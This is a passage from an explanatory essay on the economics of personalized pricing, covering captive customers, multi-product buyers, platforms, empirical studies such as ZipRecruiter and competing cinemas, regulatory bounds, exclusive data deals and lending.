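The devoted customers in the earlier example much preferred one product. Captive customers consider only one seller, perhaps out of habit or because comparing prices is a chore, so their second-best option is to buy nothing. *Discriminating Against Captive Customers* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2018) gives the example of energy companies, whose inactive customers end up on an expensive default tariff while others shop around for cheap deals.

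In their model, two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Some customers are captive to one seller or the other, and the rest compare prices and buy from the cheaper seller. If each seller has to charge all its customers the same price, neither settles on a fixed price. A seller that charges a high price loses the customers who compare, but one that charges a low price gives its captive customers a discount they didn't need. Both sellers therefore vary their prices at random, like shops that hold irregular sales.

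If sellers can tell who is captive, they charge captives the monopoly price and comparers a price equal to cost, so all their profit comes from captives. This never raises industry profit, because under uniform pricing each seller could already earn as much by charging everyone the monopoly price and selling only to its captives.

Consumers don't necessarily gain from this, because they buy less when the price is high. Suppose each customer buys 2 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and the monopoly price is 1. A captive pays that price for one unit, which gives the seller 1 and leaves the customer a surplus of 0.5. A comparer who pays nothing takes two units and gets a surplus of 2. Raising a customer's price from 0 to 1 therefore gives the seller 1 but costs the customer 1.5. For a given industry profit, consumers are better off when prices vary less.

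Armstrong and Vickers find that the result depends on how evenly the captives are divided. Here are three markets with this demand, per customer:

| Captive to A | Captive to B | Profit, one price for all | Profit, captives identified | Consumer surplus, one price for all | Consumer surplus, captives identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
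| 50% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

When the sellers are evenly matched, profit doesn't change and consumers lose. When only A has captives, consumers gain because uniform pricing had kept prices high. A had little reason to compete for the comparers, and B only had to undercut A.

The middle row comes from Tekdir (2026), *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*. In that market, identifying the captives makes both sides worse off. Tekdir also calculates the range of possible consumer surplus at each level of industry profit when nobody knows how many customers are captive to each seller. At a profit of 0.5 per customer, consumer surplus ranges from 1.25 to 1.44. It is lowest when sellers separate captives from comparers completely, and highest when the two sellers have equal numbers of captives and can't sort their customers at all.

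Exact knowledge of who is captive doesn't help the sellers, but rougher knowledge can. *Welfare of Competitive Price Discrimination with Captive Consumers* (Chen, Shi and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with 36 customers, of whom 16 are captive to A, 8 are captive to B and 12 compare prices. The sellers earn the most when A's 16 captives are grouped with 8 comparers, and B's 8 captives with the other 4. In each group, only one seller has captives, so that seller competes less aggressively and its rival doesn't need to cut prices much.

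With the same demand as above, this grouping raises profit from 0.76 to 0.89 per customer and cuts consumer surplus from 1.06 to 0.79. Separating captives from comparers exactly would instead lower profit to 0.67 and consumer surplus to 1.00. Chen and colleagues prove that the grouping that is most profitable for sellers always leaves consumers worse off than uniform pricing does.

Another grouping helps consumers. One group holds 8 of A's captives, all 8 of B's captives and the 12 comparers, and the other holds A's remaining 8 captives. The sellers are now evenly matched in the first group and compete hard, so consumer surplus rises to 1.16. Both groupings use the same data, so the effect on consumers depends largely on who does the sorting. Armstrong and Vickers show that chance can also produce a harmful grouping. If sellers see only a noisy signal of who is captive, the signal can divide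 an even market into two lopsided ones, which raises profit and lowers consumer surplus.

### Customers who buy from several sellers

The cases so far assume that each customer buys from at most one seller. But many people subscribe to more than one streaming service. Lu and Matsushima (2024), in *Personalized Pricing When Consumers Can Purchase Multiple Items*, cite a survey of about 8,000 people in which almost half had played at least two of three well-known shooting games. When a customer is going to buy both products, the sellers no longer compete for that customer, and each can charge the full value its product adds for someone who has the other.

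Lu and Matsushima study this on the same kind of street as before. Suppose again that a customer values one product at 3 minus the distance to its seller. Buying the second product as well adds *v* minus the distance to its seller.

| Extra value *v* | Profit per seller, uniform | Profit per seller, personalized | Consumer surplus, uniform | Consumer surplus, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
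| 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

When *v* is 0.4, nobody buys a second product and the result is the same as on the original street. When *v* is 1.05, everyone buys one product at the uniform price but two at personalized prices, and both sellers and consumers gain. When *v* is 2, everyone buys both products either way, so personalized pricing only lets sellers take more from each customer, and consumer surplus falls by half.

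Consumers lose whenever *v* is above 1.25. They can also lose when *v* is between about 1.09 and 1.25, because uniform prices in that range may already lead some people to buy both products. This can happen even when the products are similar, as with two streaming services that have different shows.

In *The interaction between personalized pricing and multi-item purchases*, Lu and Matsushima (2025) draw customers' values from an exponential distribution instead of placing customers along a street. They find that personalized pricing always benefits sellers and report that it sometimes benefits consumers, but their formula for consumer surplus under uniform pricing seems to contain an error. Suppose the lowest possible value is 1, and owning one product reduces the value of the other by 1. The uniform price is 1, and a customer who buys only their favorite keeps a surplus of 1.5 on average.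 The option to buy a second product at the same prices can't make anyone worse off, so average surplus must be at least 1.5, but the formula gives 0.64. With personalized prices, everyone buys both products and keeps 1, so consumers lose in this example.

### Platforms and costly search

Consumers can also lose when each of them buys from exactly one seller, if prices affect more than how buyer and seller split the value of a sale. Lu, Matsushima and Shekhar (2025), in *Welfare implications of personalized pricing in competitive platform markets*, study platforms such as food delivery apps, which serve both diners and restaurants. When restaurants see a low public price for diners, they expect many customers and will pay higher fees to join. This gives the platforms an extra reason to keep prices for diners low.

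Restaurants can't see the personalized prices that platforms offer diners, so those prices don't affect how many diners restaurants expect. The platforms then have less reason to cut prices, and diners can end up paying more than under uniform pricing if restaurants value access to them highly. In that case, restaurants gain from lower fees and total surplus rises, even though diners are worse off.

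The result can also reverse when sellers predict something other than taste. In *Privacy in Search Markets* (Marstaller 2026), sellers learn how much trouble it is for a shopper to look at another offer. A shopper who finds searching tiresome is less likely to walk away from a high price, so every seller wants to charge that shopper more.

In Marstaller's model, production is free and the price for a group is 1 divided by the group's average price sensitivity. Suppose half of all shoppers have a sensitivity of 3 and the other half 1. Sellers that can't tell them apart charge everyone 0.50. Sellers that can tell them apart charge the more sensitive half 0.33 and the other half 1, or 0.67 on average. Everyone still buys, so the sellers' gain comes entirely from shoppers.

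If searching is so tiresome that some people never start, hiding search costs from sellers could help or hurt consumers. It brings in people who would otherwise not have searched, but they are less sensitive to price, so their arrival raises the price for everyone else.

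## What have studies of personalized pricing measured?

In the models, competition returns the gains to consumers in some markets but not in others, depending on how many people buy and what the sellers know about them. Studies of real customers can help show which case is closer to reality. Many of these studies cover a single seller, because a company can experiment with its own prices but not its rival's.

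### ZipRecruiter

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran two pricing experiments with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company. Nearly half of its customers are small firms, typically with fewer than 50 employees, that want to fill one to three jobs. In 2015 these firms paid $99 a month for a service that matches their vacancies with suitable résumés. A new customer answers questions about its business and the job before it sees a price. Dubé and Misra used twelve of the answers to create 133 variables for predicting what each customer would pay.

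In September 2015 they offered 7,867 new customers one of ten monthly prices at random, from $19 to $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced the share who subscribed by only a quarter, from 24% to 18%. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so $99 was far too low for its own profit. Dubé and Misra then estimated how each customer would respond to any price, and calculated the most profitable uniform price and the most profitable personal prices. These are their estimates per prospective customer, whether or not the customer subscribed:

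| Pricing | Price | Share who subscribe | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal prices, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |
| Personal prices, no cap | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |

Without a cap, personal prices raise revenue by 19% over the best uniform price. They raise it by 86% over the old price of $99, but most of that increase comes from charging everybody more, since a uniform price of $327 already raises revenue by 55%.

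About 63% of customers get a personal price below $327, yet consumer surplus falls by a quarter because the customers who pay more had the most surplus to lose. ZipRecruiter gains $7.56 per prospective customer, and customers lose $23.81. This loss is the least certain number in the study, because about a quarter of the personal prices are above $399, the highest price in the experiment. With the cap, ZipRecruiter gains $3.20 and customers lose $1.94. ZipRecruiter's managers wanted the cap partly because they feared that higher prices would damage goodwill.

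In November 2015 the researchers tested the prices on prospective ZipRecruiter customers. They offered about a quarter of them $99, another quarter $249, and the rest a personal price of up to $499. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 respectively, close to what the model had predicted. Personal prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, but if the two were equally profitable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249 for everyone.

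CCIA's *Personalized Discounts, Public Gains* (2025) cites a trial at "a large digital platform", apparently ZipRecruiter, as showing that more than 60% of consumers pay less under personalization. That figure compares personal prices with $327, which ZipRecruiter never charged. Every personal price in the September estimates was higher than the $99 that customers were paying. Dubé and Misra reasonably use $327 as the benchmark, because a company that learns its customers' demand will raise its price anyway. But CCIA doesn't mention the benchmark or the fall in total consumer surplus.

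Someone who cares more about small gains to customers with little surplus than about large losses to customers with a lot might still prefer personal prices. When Dubé and Misra gave extra weight to customers with little surplus, personal prices produced higher welfare than a single price of $327, by a little or a lot depending on the weight. The firms that paid more tended to be larger, with about 20 employees compared with 10.

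They also asked what would happen if the law let ZipRecruiter use only some of the answers. They sorted the answers into six groups, such as the state where the job was and the benefits it offered, and tried every combination. Customers did worse than under the uniform price in every case, and in several cases they did worse than if ZipRecruiter had used all the answers. This fits the theory of a single seller, in which finer data can raise or lower consumer surplus.

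### Netflix

ZipRecruiter's customers volunteered their information, whereas Shiller (2020) studied prices based on people's web browsing. Using data from 2006, when Netflix rented DVDs by mail, Shiller estimated that personal prices based on browsing histories would have raised Netflix's profit by 12.99%, compared with 0.25% for personal prices based on demographics alone.

*Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016), an earlier version with slightly higher profit figures, explains the method. A market research company recorded 61,312 computer users' visits to 4,788 popular websites. The data directly showed whether someone subscribed to Netflix for only a few people, so Shiller counted the others as subscribers if they looked at more than two pages per visit to Netflix's site. He then used machine learning to estimate each person's chance of subscribing.

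Netflix didn't change its prices during the year, so the data couldn't show how people respond to price. Shiller instead assumed that Netflix had set its prices to maximize profit, and worked out how sensitive to price its customers must have been for those prices to be the most profitable. The ZipRecruiter experiment shows that this assumption is risky, because anyone who had assumed that $99 was the most profitable price would have badly underestimated what customers were willing to pay.

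In the 2016 version, consumer surplus falls by 1.79%, total surplus rises by 0.50%, and some customers pay nearly double what others do. Netflix would charge more to people who visited Amazon or Wikipedia. Few customers would guess that, and even fewer would change their browsing to pay less for DVDs.

Older studies found much smaller gains from the data that sellers could realistically use. Dubé and Misra cite Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), who concluded that demographic information had limited value for setting personal prices on branded groceries. The gains at ZipRecruiter and Netflix are large because the data there were better predictors of what each customer would pay. In both cases customers as a group lost, as in the model of a single seller with detailed data, though at Netflix they lost little.

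### Why one seller's experiment can't show what rivals would do

These studies assume that other companies keep their prices unchanged. That was reasonable for Netflix in 2006, since the only other company renting DVDs by mail was Blockbuster, whose plan was unpopular until late in the year. ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from rivals because the new prices were higher than the old one, so there was no price cut to match. That is a good reason not to expect a price war, but a rival with similar data could still offer a discount to the customers whom ZipRecruiter charges $499. ZipRecruiter's estimates of what those customers will pay would then be too high.

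Companies' own tests have the same weakness, as the cinema experiment showed. Dubé and colleagues mention a phone campaign that sent Dunkin' Donuts coupons to competitors' customers. Of those who clicked on the coupon and took a further step, 3.6% redeemed it, but that figure holds only if competitors do nothing in response.

To calculate a rival's best response, a researcher has to know how customers would choose at many combinations of the two sellers' prices. Ordinary sales records rarely provide this information, because prices in one market tend to move together. The sellers face the same costs and seasons and watch each other. An experiment could vary the two prices independently, but in most markets competitors could not legally coordinate their prices, even for research.

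### Two cinemas and 18,000 phones

Dubé and colleagues got around this by using a mobile phone company that sent text-message offers on behalf of many clients. The company could therefore vary prices at once for two cinemas in shopping malls 4 km apart, without the cinemas coordinating.

On a Saturday between 11 and noon, the phone company detected about 57,000 subscribers within 500 meters of either mall. The researchers sampled 18,000 of them and sorted them into four groups, by which mall they were near and whether they had recently visited its cinema. A recent visit meant that the subscriber's phone had spent at least 90 consecutive minutes there during the previous two months.

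Each person received up to two messages, each offering a ticket for that day. The regular price was 75 yuan. The nearer cinema offered 20% off, 40% off or nothing, and the farther cinema offered 40% off, 60% off or nothing. About 500 people in each of the four groups got each of the nine combinations.

When only the nearer cinema made an offer, 2.3% of people bought a ticket at 20% off and 5.2% at 40% off. When only the farther cinema made one, 0.35% bought at 40% off and 2.8% at 60% off. Nobody in the experiment went to the farther cinema at full price. So each cinema could attract people from the other's neighborhood, but only with a deep discount.

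The nearer cinema could largely block these offers with its own discount. Raising the farther cinema's discount from 40% to 60% added 2.5 percentage points to the farther cinema's sales if the nearer cinema did nothing, but 0.7 points if the nearer cinema gave 20% off. Offers from the farther cinema had no measurable effect on the nearer one's sales, which means that most of the people they attracted would otherwise have gone to neither.

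The researchers had hoped to read each cinema's best price directly from the results, but it was lower than any price they had tested. They therefore fitted a statistical model of demand to the purchases and used it to calculate prices from which neither cinema would want to move. The cinemas were less than half full, so the model treats an extra customer as costless. These are the calculated prices in yuan:

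| Pricing | Customers | Cinema A | Cinema B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Everyone | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| By location | People near A | 19.6 | 10.6 |
| By location | People near B | 10.5 | 20.1 |
| By past visits | Recent visitors | 22.9 | 23.8 |
| By past visits | Everyone else | 18.6 | 17.8 |

Even the uniform price is only about a quarter of the regular one. The cinemas had been charging the same price for a Saturday morning as for a busy evening, and the cheapest improvement was to stop doing that. The next table shows how much targeting adds to each cinema's profit, compared with uniform prices at this lower level:

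| Targeting by | A's gain if only A targets | A's gain if both do | B's gain if only B targets | B's gain if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1.18% | 0.14% | 3.82% | 2.44% |
| Past visits | 0.45% | 0.95% | 0.94% | 1.18% |
| Location and past visits | 1.83% | 0.63% | 4.51% | 1.86% |

### Why rivalry cut one return and raised the other

When both cinemas target prices by location, each cuts its price by about 45% for people near the other. Neither can raise its price much for people near its own location, and A raises its price there by only 1.5%. Competing for each other's customers takes away most of A's gain from targeting and about a third of B's.

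When the two cinemas set prices using data on past visits, their price rises support each other. If only A raises its price to recent visitors, some switch to B, which limits how much A can charge. If B raises its price too, those customers have nowhere cheaper to go, so A can raise its own further. The cinemas also compete hardest for recent visitors, so they gain from competing less for them. Occasional visitors hardly ever switch between the cinemas, and their prices fall by only 4% to 6%.

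Both cinemas still earned more than under uniform pricing, unlike the sellers on the street. One reason is that the street's market is fully covered, so every customer one shop poaches is one the other loses. At the cinemas, most people who took a poaching offer were new buyers, so a discount could raise one cinema's sales without reducing the other's much. Another reason is that the cinemas knew only which group a person belonged to, so they couldn't compete away the margin on each individual.

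The estimated gains from location targeting are small for both cinemas, and A may not gain at all. Dubé and colleagues estimate that A has about a 48% chance of earning less than under uniform prices, and B about a 9% chance. With the logit, a simpler and common model of demand, location targeting became a prisoner's dilemma in which both cinemas earned less than under uniform pricing. But the logit fitted the purchases less well, mainly because it couldn't reproduce how recent visitors moved between the two cinemas, so the main result is more likely to be right.

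Having more data didn't reliably help a cinema once its rival had the same data. Cinema A earned more using past visits alone than using both past visits and location, and cinema B earned more using location alone than using both. In the published version of the study (2017), Dubé and colleagues report that, given the choice, both cinemas would target by past visits alone rather than combine the two.

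### What happened to the cinemas' customers

The study reports profits but not consumer surplus, which can be roughly estimated from its prices and purchase rates. At the uniform prices, every 1,000 people who receive messages buy about 256 tickets, 237 of them for the nearer cinema.

If both cinemas target by location and everyone buys exactly what they bought before, the 237 people who go to the nearer cinema pay about 197 yuan more in total and the other 19 pay 159 yuan less, so customers lose 38 yuan. Some people will change what they buy, but only if it suits them better, so the loss can't be larger than 38 yuan and may become a gain. Nine more discount buyers per 1,000 people would be enough to produce a gain, if each gains about half the discount. That seems likely, because the farther cinema's price falls by almost half.

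When the cinemas target prices by past visits, the same calculation gives customers a total loss of at most 93 yuan, because recent visitors pay 274 yuan more and everyone else pays 181 yuan less. Customers probably lose even after allowing for the recent visitors who stay at home, because the price cuts are too small to bring in many new buyers. The two cinemas together gain about 53 yuan.

These sums are tiny compared with the roughly 4,900 yuan the 1,000 people spend on tickets, but they fit what the theory predicts for the two kinds of data.

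Nobody has observed the two cinemas settling on these prices. The calculation treats a single hour as if it would repeat and gives customers no chance to adapt. If the cinemas made these offers regularly, people could pass by the other mall to collect a discount, or wait until they no longer counted as recent visitors. Dubé and colleagues cite Chen, Li and Sun (2015), who show in a model that price competition intensifies when customers move around to collect discounts.

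### Other markets with rivals

Few other studies have measured what targeting does to competing sellers. Dubé and colleagues summarize two on packaged goods. Besanko, Dubé and Gupta (2003) modeled ketchup sales in which manufacturers and retailers compete and can send targeted coupons, and found that targeting didn't set off an all-out price war. Pancras and Sudhir (2007) reached the same conclusion for a market in which one company sells customer data and targeting services to competing firms.

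Coupons may still push prices down. Nevo and Wolfram (2002) found that shelf prices of breakfast cereals in the United States tend to be lower when coupons are available. In the model of newspaper coupons on the street, by contrast, sellers use coupons to raise the regular price.

Kehoe, Larsen and Pastorino (2022), in *Dynamic Competition in the Era of Big Data*, tracked several hundred thousand buyers' purchases of new Apple and Samsung phones and tablets on eBay between 2014 and 2017. The sellers had charged everyone the same price. The researchers estimated buyers' tastes from these sales, added known figures for the two manufacturers' costs, and simulated what would happen if Apple and Samsung could set a price for each person.

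Their model differs from the street model because buyers learn what they like by using products. A person who buys a Samsung tablet also learns something about Samsung phones. The price therefore reflects the gap between the buyer's best and second-best options, minus the value of what the buyer would have learned by choosing the rival. Suppose a buyer values Apple's phone $80 more than Samsung's but would have learned something worth $30 from trying the Samsung. Apple can then charge only $50 more than Samsung's lowest offer. If Samsung's best alternative changes to a product the buyer would learn less from, Apple's price jumps. One customer's price can therefore go up and down over time with no change in costs.

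Kehoe and colleagues found that a significant fraction of buyers, those with similar expectations of the two brands, would be better off with personal prices. Buyers who strongly preferred one brand would be worse off, and the sellers would earn more from them. *The Impact of Big Data on Dynamic Personalized Pricing*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the project, concludes that competitive personalized pricing can benefit the average consumer.

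This is the closest to a direct test of the second-best rule on ordinary goods, and the pattern of winners and losers matches the rule's prediction. But the personal prices are simulated, and the model gives both companies the same full knowledge of each buyer's purchases and experiences, although Apple and Samsung don't share their customer files. According to the project summary, consumers gain if more than one firm has a consumer's data for the same product, and a market where only one firm has it could turn out differently.

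Dubé and colleagues cite Borenstein and Rose (1994), who found more price discrimination on airline routes with more competition. That supports the earlier point that a wide spread of prices isn't a sign of weak competition. CCIA cites a 2022 working paper on US airlines in which algorithmic pricing rules raised revenue by 4% to 5% and consumer surplus by about 3%. CCIA classifies this as dynamic pricing, where the fare depends on when a traveler buys and how demand is changing. Everyone who books late pays more, so the result is evidence about forecasting demand, not about predicting individual customers.

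### How common is it?

Dubé and Misra say the extent of personalized pricing is unknown, and quote the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which found in 2015 that examples "remain fairly limited". In 2022, Kehoe and colleagues described their work as an analysis of a world "towards which we are headed", but noted that personalized deals were already common at large American grocers, pharmacies and department stores.

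Outsiders have tried to detect personalized pricing by requesting the same product's price from different accounts or devices and comparing the results. Shiller cites two such audits, by Mikians and colleagues (2012) and Hannak and colleagues (2014), which found some evidence of personalized pricing online. Such audits compare prices on web pages, so they miss emailed coupons and discounts that an app applies at checkout. ZipRecruiter would also have been hard to audit, because customers had to fill in a registration form before they saw any price.

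In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, began an inquiry into what it called surveillance pricing. It asked what kinds of personal data retailers can use to set prices and which companies help them do it. In *The Price is Right*, a guide for retailers from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, Spivack (2026) reports that the agency's new leaders cancelled a planned public comment period in 2025. Spivack thinks this likely means the inquiry is over, so the agency probably won't produce an official count.

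According to Spivack, the most common forms of personalized pricing are targeted discounts and loyalty programs. A shop may send a coupon to someone who hasn't bought anything for a while or who left goods in an online cart. Spivack says sellers could also estimate the most a person would pay from data they have on the person's spending, ZIP code or device, but gives no figures for how many do.

Spann and colleagues surveyed pricing managers, getting 71 usable responses, and interviewed five senior pricing experts. They conclude that fear of customer backlash discourages companies from using pricing algorithms unfairly. That is plausible, and ZipRecruiter's cap is an example. But managers have little reason to describe their own pricing as unfair. Also, about four fifths of the respondents worked for companies that made less than a quarter of their sales online. Personal prices are easiest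 to set online, so the survey covers few of the companies most likely to use them.

Personalized pricing can leave customers worse off overall even when most of them get discounts, because the regular price may be higher than the single price they would otherwise have paid. If ZipRecruiter had advertised a price of $499 and sent each customer a discount down to their personal price, at least three quarters of its customers would have received $100 off or more. Consumer surplus would still have been 2% lower than if everyone had been charged $327.

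### Judging a price change from the outside

A regulator that suspects a seller has started to sort its customers usually can't run an experiment to find out who gained. The bounds that Thereze and Vaidya published in October 2026 require only data on prices and sales. Their key assumption is that the seller chose the most profitable price each time, which rules out any demand curve that would have made a different price more profitable.

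In one of their examples, with the numbers scaled up, a seller with no costs charges everyone $100 and sells 100 units. It then divides its customers into two groups and sells 70 units to one at $80 and 40 to the other at $120. The regulator sees only these prices and quantities.

The group that now pays $120 brings in $4,800. If more than 48 of its members had been willing to pay $100, the seller would have earned more by charging that group $100. So at most 48 of the original 100 buyers were in this group, and at least 52 were in the group that now pays $80. Those buyers save $20 each, for a total of at least $1,040.

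The losses are also limited. The 40 people who pay $120 lose $20 each, or $800 in total. Up to 8 others have stopped buying, and each loses less than $20, because the most they would have paid was between $100 and $120. The same argument about the seller's choice applies at every price in between, and it limits their combined loss to $75. Total losses are therefore at most $875, so customers gain at least $1,040 − $875 = $165, whatever their demand looks like.

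If the higher price were $240 instead of $120 and everything else stayed the same, the 40 people who pay it would lose at least $140 each, or $5,600 in total. By a similar argument, the group that pays $80 would gain at most about $1,250, so customers as a whole would lose at least $4,350.

Sales rise from 100 to 110 units in both examples. CCIA describes higher output as a simple sign that total surplus has probably gone up, but the examples show that a regulator can infer very little from it about how consumers fared.

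The method also checks whether sorting can explain the new prices. If the first group had bought 90 units at $80, the seller could originally have charged everyone $80 and sold at least 130 units, for at least $10,400. It earned only $10,000 at $100, so $100 can't have been its best price. Either the seller had made a mistake or something else had changed, such as demand. The revenue from all the groups together must also be at least as high as before, since a seller that maximizes revenue wouldn't sort its customers if doing so lowered its revenue.

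The bounds don't always settle the question, and Thereze and Vaidya suggest using them as a screen to decide which cases deserve a full study. A regulator would still need the prices people paid, including discounts, and would probably have to get them from the seller.

The bounds also apply only to a seller with no rivals, because they assume that customers' demand stayed the same while the seller's prices changed. If two sellers start to personalize at about the same time, each seller's price changes alter each group's demand for the other's product. At the cinemas, for example, B's discounts near A's mall reduced what A could charge there. Someone who looked only at A's prices and sales would mistake the effect of B's discounts for a change in how much people wanted to see a film.

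## What happens when one seller predicts better than its rivals?

In most of the examples so far, rivals had the same data, but often one seller knows more than the others. Rhodes and Zhou give the example of Amazon, which has a lot of data on how its customers shop and could in principle set personal prices for its own products. Many of the third-party sellers on its site are small retailers without such data. A bank likewise sees how its own customers handle their money, and an insurer sees its own customers' claims.

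When only one seller on the street personalized its prices, consumers did better than with uniform prices but worse than when both sellers personalized. In other markets, having one informed seller can leave consumers worse off than in either of those cases.

### One informed seller

One market from the previous section has two sellers with no costs. Each customer's value for each product is at least 1 and averages 2, and the amount above 1 follows an exponential distribution. Everyone buys. Consumer surplus is 1.5 whether both sellers charge a uniform price of 1 or both personalize their prices.

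Now suppose only seller A has data. As on the street, B posts a price first, and A then makes each customer an offer. A has no costs, so it can win every customer except those who prefer B's product by more than B's price. If B raises its price, it loses these remaining customers at the same rate as it lost its old ones, so its best price is still 1, and it sells to 18% of the market.

A sells to the other 82%, charging each of them a price that makes its product exactly as good a deal as B's product at 1. Every customer therefore gets a surplus equal to their value for B's product minus 1, whichever product they buy. This surplus averages 1.0, down from 1.5. Customers who prefer B are as well off as under uniform pricing, while customers who prefer A lose the extra surplus they got from buying their favorite at a posted price.

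Seller A's profit rises from 0.5 to 1.18, and seller B's falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Together the sellers gain 0.37, less than the 0.5 that consumers lose. The 0.13 difference is waste, because 32% of customers prefer B's product but buy A's.

The table compares consumer surplus in this market with two others where fewer people buy:

| Market | Share who buy at uniform prices | Neither seller has data | Only A has data | Both have data |
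|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values start at 1, no cost | 100% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Values start at 0, no cost | 60% | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Values start at 0, cost of 1 | 25% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

In the bottom row, each seller is nearly a monopolist, so consumers lose more with each seller that gets data. Rhodes and Zhou show that when costs are high enough, for a broad class of tastes, consumers do better with one informed seller than if every seller had data, but worse than if none did. When costs are low and coverage is high, their simulations with normal and extreme-value tastes show consumers doing worse with one informed seller than in either of those cases, as in the first two rows. They conclude that in high-coverage markets consumers can gain from a rule that makes a data-rich seller share its data or stop personalizing. Sharing is the riskier remedy because it would halve consumer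 surplus in the bottom row, while a return to uniform prices would nearly double it.

### Will the uninformed seller cut its price?

The result was milder on the street because B halved its posted price, from 1 to 0.5, once A could make personal offers. Nobody on the street prefers B's product by more than 1, so B would have sold nothing at its old price. B's cut also helped A's customers, since A has to match whatever deal B offers them. In the exponential market, some customers prefer B so strongly that it can rely on sales to them, so it doesn't change its price.

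Normally distributed tastes fall between these two cases. In the previous section's example, B's best margin drops from $17.72 to $10.63 if only A has data. Consumers gain $1.45 each on average compared with uniform pricing, but they would gain $6.44 if both sellers had data. So even with full coverage, the ranking depends on how many devoted customers the uninformed seller has.

In all of these full-coverage markets, though, consumers do better when both sellers have the data than when only one does, so it matters who can get data and on what terms.

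### Why a data owner may want a single buyer

Suppose the sellers can get the list of addresses on the street only from a data broker. A seller earns 0.5625 if only it has the list and 0.125 if only its rival does. If the broker offers the list to one seller and will otherwise sell it to the rival, the first seller will pay up to the difference, 0.4375.

If the broker sells the list to both sellers, each earns 0.25 with it and would earn 0.125 by refusing it. Each will therefore pay 0.125, so the broker collects 0.25 in total. The broker earns more by selling to only one seller, but consumer surplus is then 2.00 instead of 2.25.

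The buyer pays mostly to keep the list from its rival. If refusing meant that nobody got the list, a seller would pay only 0.0625 for it. After paying the broker, the buyer keeps 0.125, the same as its uninformed rival and a quarter of what each would earn if the list didn't exist.

Montes, Sand-Zantman and Valletti (2019), in *The value of personal information in online markets with endogenous privacy*, reach the same conclusion in a model where customers can pay a "privacy cost" to stop sellers from using their information. An owner that sells its data in a single block does best by selling to only one of two competing firms, because each firm then has more to gain from getting the data instead of its rival. They also find that, with two competing firms, profits fall and consumer surplus rises as hiding becomes more expensive. This fits the street, where sellers compete hardest for the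 customers they can identify. Montes and colleagues think policy makers should worry more about exclusive data deals and less about making privacy easy.

Sometimes the threat of exclusive access is enough. *The Source of Data Value* (Liu, Lu and Wang, 2026) studies an online marketplace that takes a commission on sales and sells its merchants a tool for targeting customers. Amazon, for example, charges a 15% commission in several categories and lets eligible brands send discounts of 10% to 50% to groups such as repeat buyers.

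Suppose the street is such a marketplace, with a 15% commission. Without the tool, each seller takes in 0.5 and the marketplace earns 0.15. If both sellers use the tool, their revenue halves and the commission falls to 0.075. But a seller without the tool would take in only 0.125, instead of 0.25, if its rival had it. Sellers keep 85% of their revenue, so each will pay up to 0.106 to avoid this loss. If the marketplace charges that much, it earns about 0.29 from fees and commission, nearly twice what it earned without the tool.

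Liu and colleagues separate two reasons to buy data. The sales-revenue effect is the change in a seller's revenue when both sellers use the data instead of neither, here −0.25. The competition-threat effect is the revenue a seller would lose if only its rival had the data, compared with neither having it, here 0.375. Strong demand for a data service is therefore poor evidence that the service helps sellers, and even poorer evidence that it helps their customers. In the street example, the marketplace gains from selling the tool as long as its commission is below a third. In their main model the marketplace always sells to both merchants, but with these numbers it would earn more, about 0.475, by selling to only one.

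The threat disappears if customers can stay anonymous and still buy. A customer gains nothing by being known to only one seller, because that seller will do no more than match the deal the customer could get from the other. If being identified also has a small drawback for the customer, nobody agrees to it, and exclusive data are worthless. The marketplace can then make money from the tool only if the sellers' revenue rises when both use it.

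Liu and colleagues' result is in tension with Montes and colleagues' advice to worry less about privacy. In Montes and colleagues' older model, customers pay to hide, so many stay visible. In Liu and colleagues' model, customers lose out when sellers use their information, so they all hide when only one seller is informed. The result also assumes that every customer dislikes being identified at least slightly, and that sellers can't promise a good personal price in advance. A loyalty scheme that guarantees members a discount would break the second assumption.

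### Predicting who will repay

If customers differ only in their tastes, an uninformed seller loses sales but never loses money on a customer who buys. It can lose money on buyers when some customers cost more to serve than others, and lending is the clearest example.

Suppose each applicant wants to borrow 100. Of every 100 applicants, 80 will repay whatever they agreed to, and 20 will repay nothing. Nobody will agree to repay more than 150. Two lenders each offer a loan at a set repayment, and each applicant takes the lower offer.

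If neither lender can tell the two kinds of applicant apart, both ask for 125 in repayment. Four out of five borrowers repay, so a loan brings in 100 on average, which is what it costs. A lender that asked for more would lose its customers, and one that asked for less would lose money.

If both lenders can tell who will repay, they compete for those borrowers until the price is 100, and the others get no loan.

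Suppose now that only lender A can tell good borrowers from bad ones, so it lends only to the good ones. If lender B keeps asking for 125, A can offer the good borrowers 124 and leave B with the 20 bad ones, on whom B loses everything. Raising its price doesn't help B, because A can undercut any price it can foresee. But B wouldn't stay out of the market either, because A would then ask for 150, and B could offer 149, win every borrower and make a profit.

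Both lenders must therefore vary their prices unpredictably. If B asks for *p*, it loses an average of 20 per applicant on bad borrowers and earns *p* − 100 on each good borrower it wins. Four fifths of applicants are good, and B wins them only when A has asked for more than *p*. B breaks even at every price it might use only if the chance of that is 25/(*p* − 100). This chance is 100% at a price of 125, 62.5% at 140 and 50% at 150, so A must ask for 150 half the time and something between 125 and 150 otherwise.

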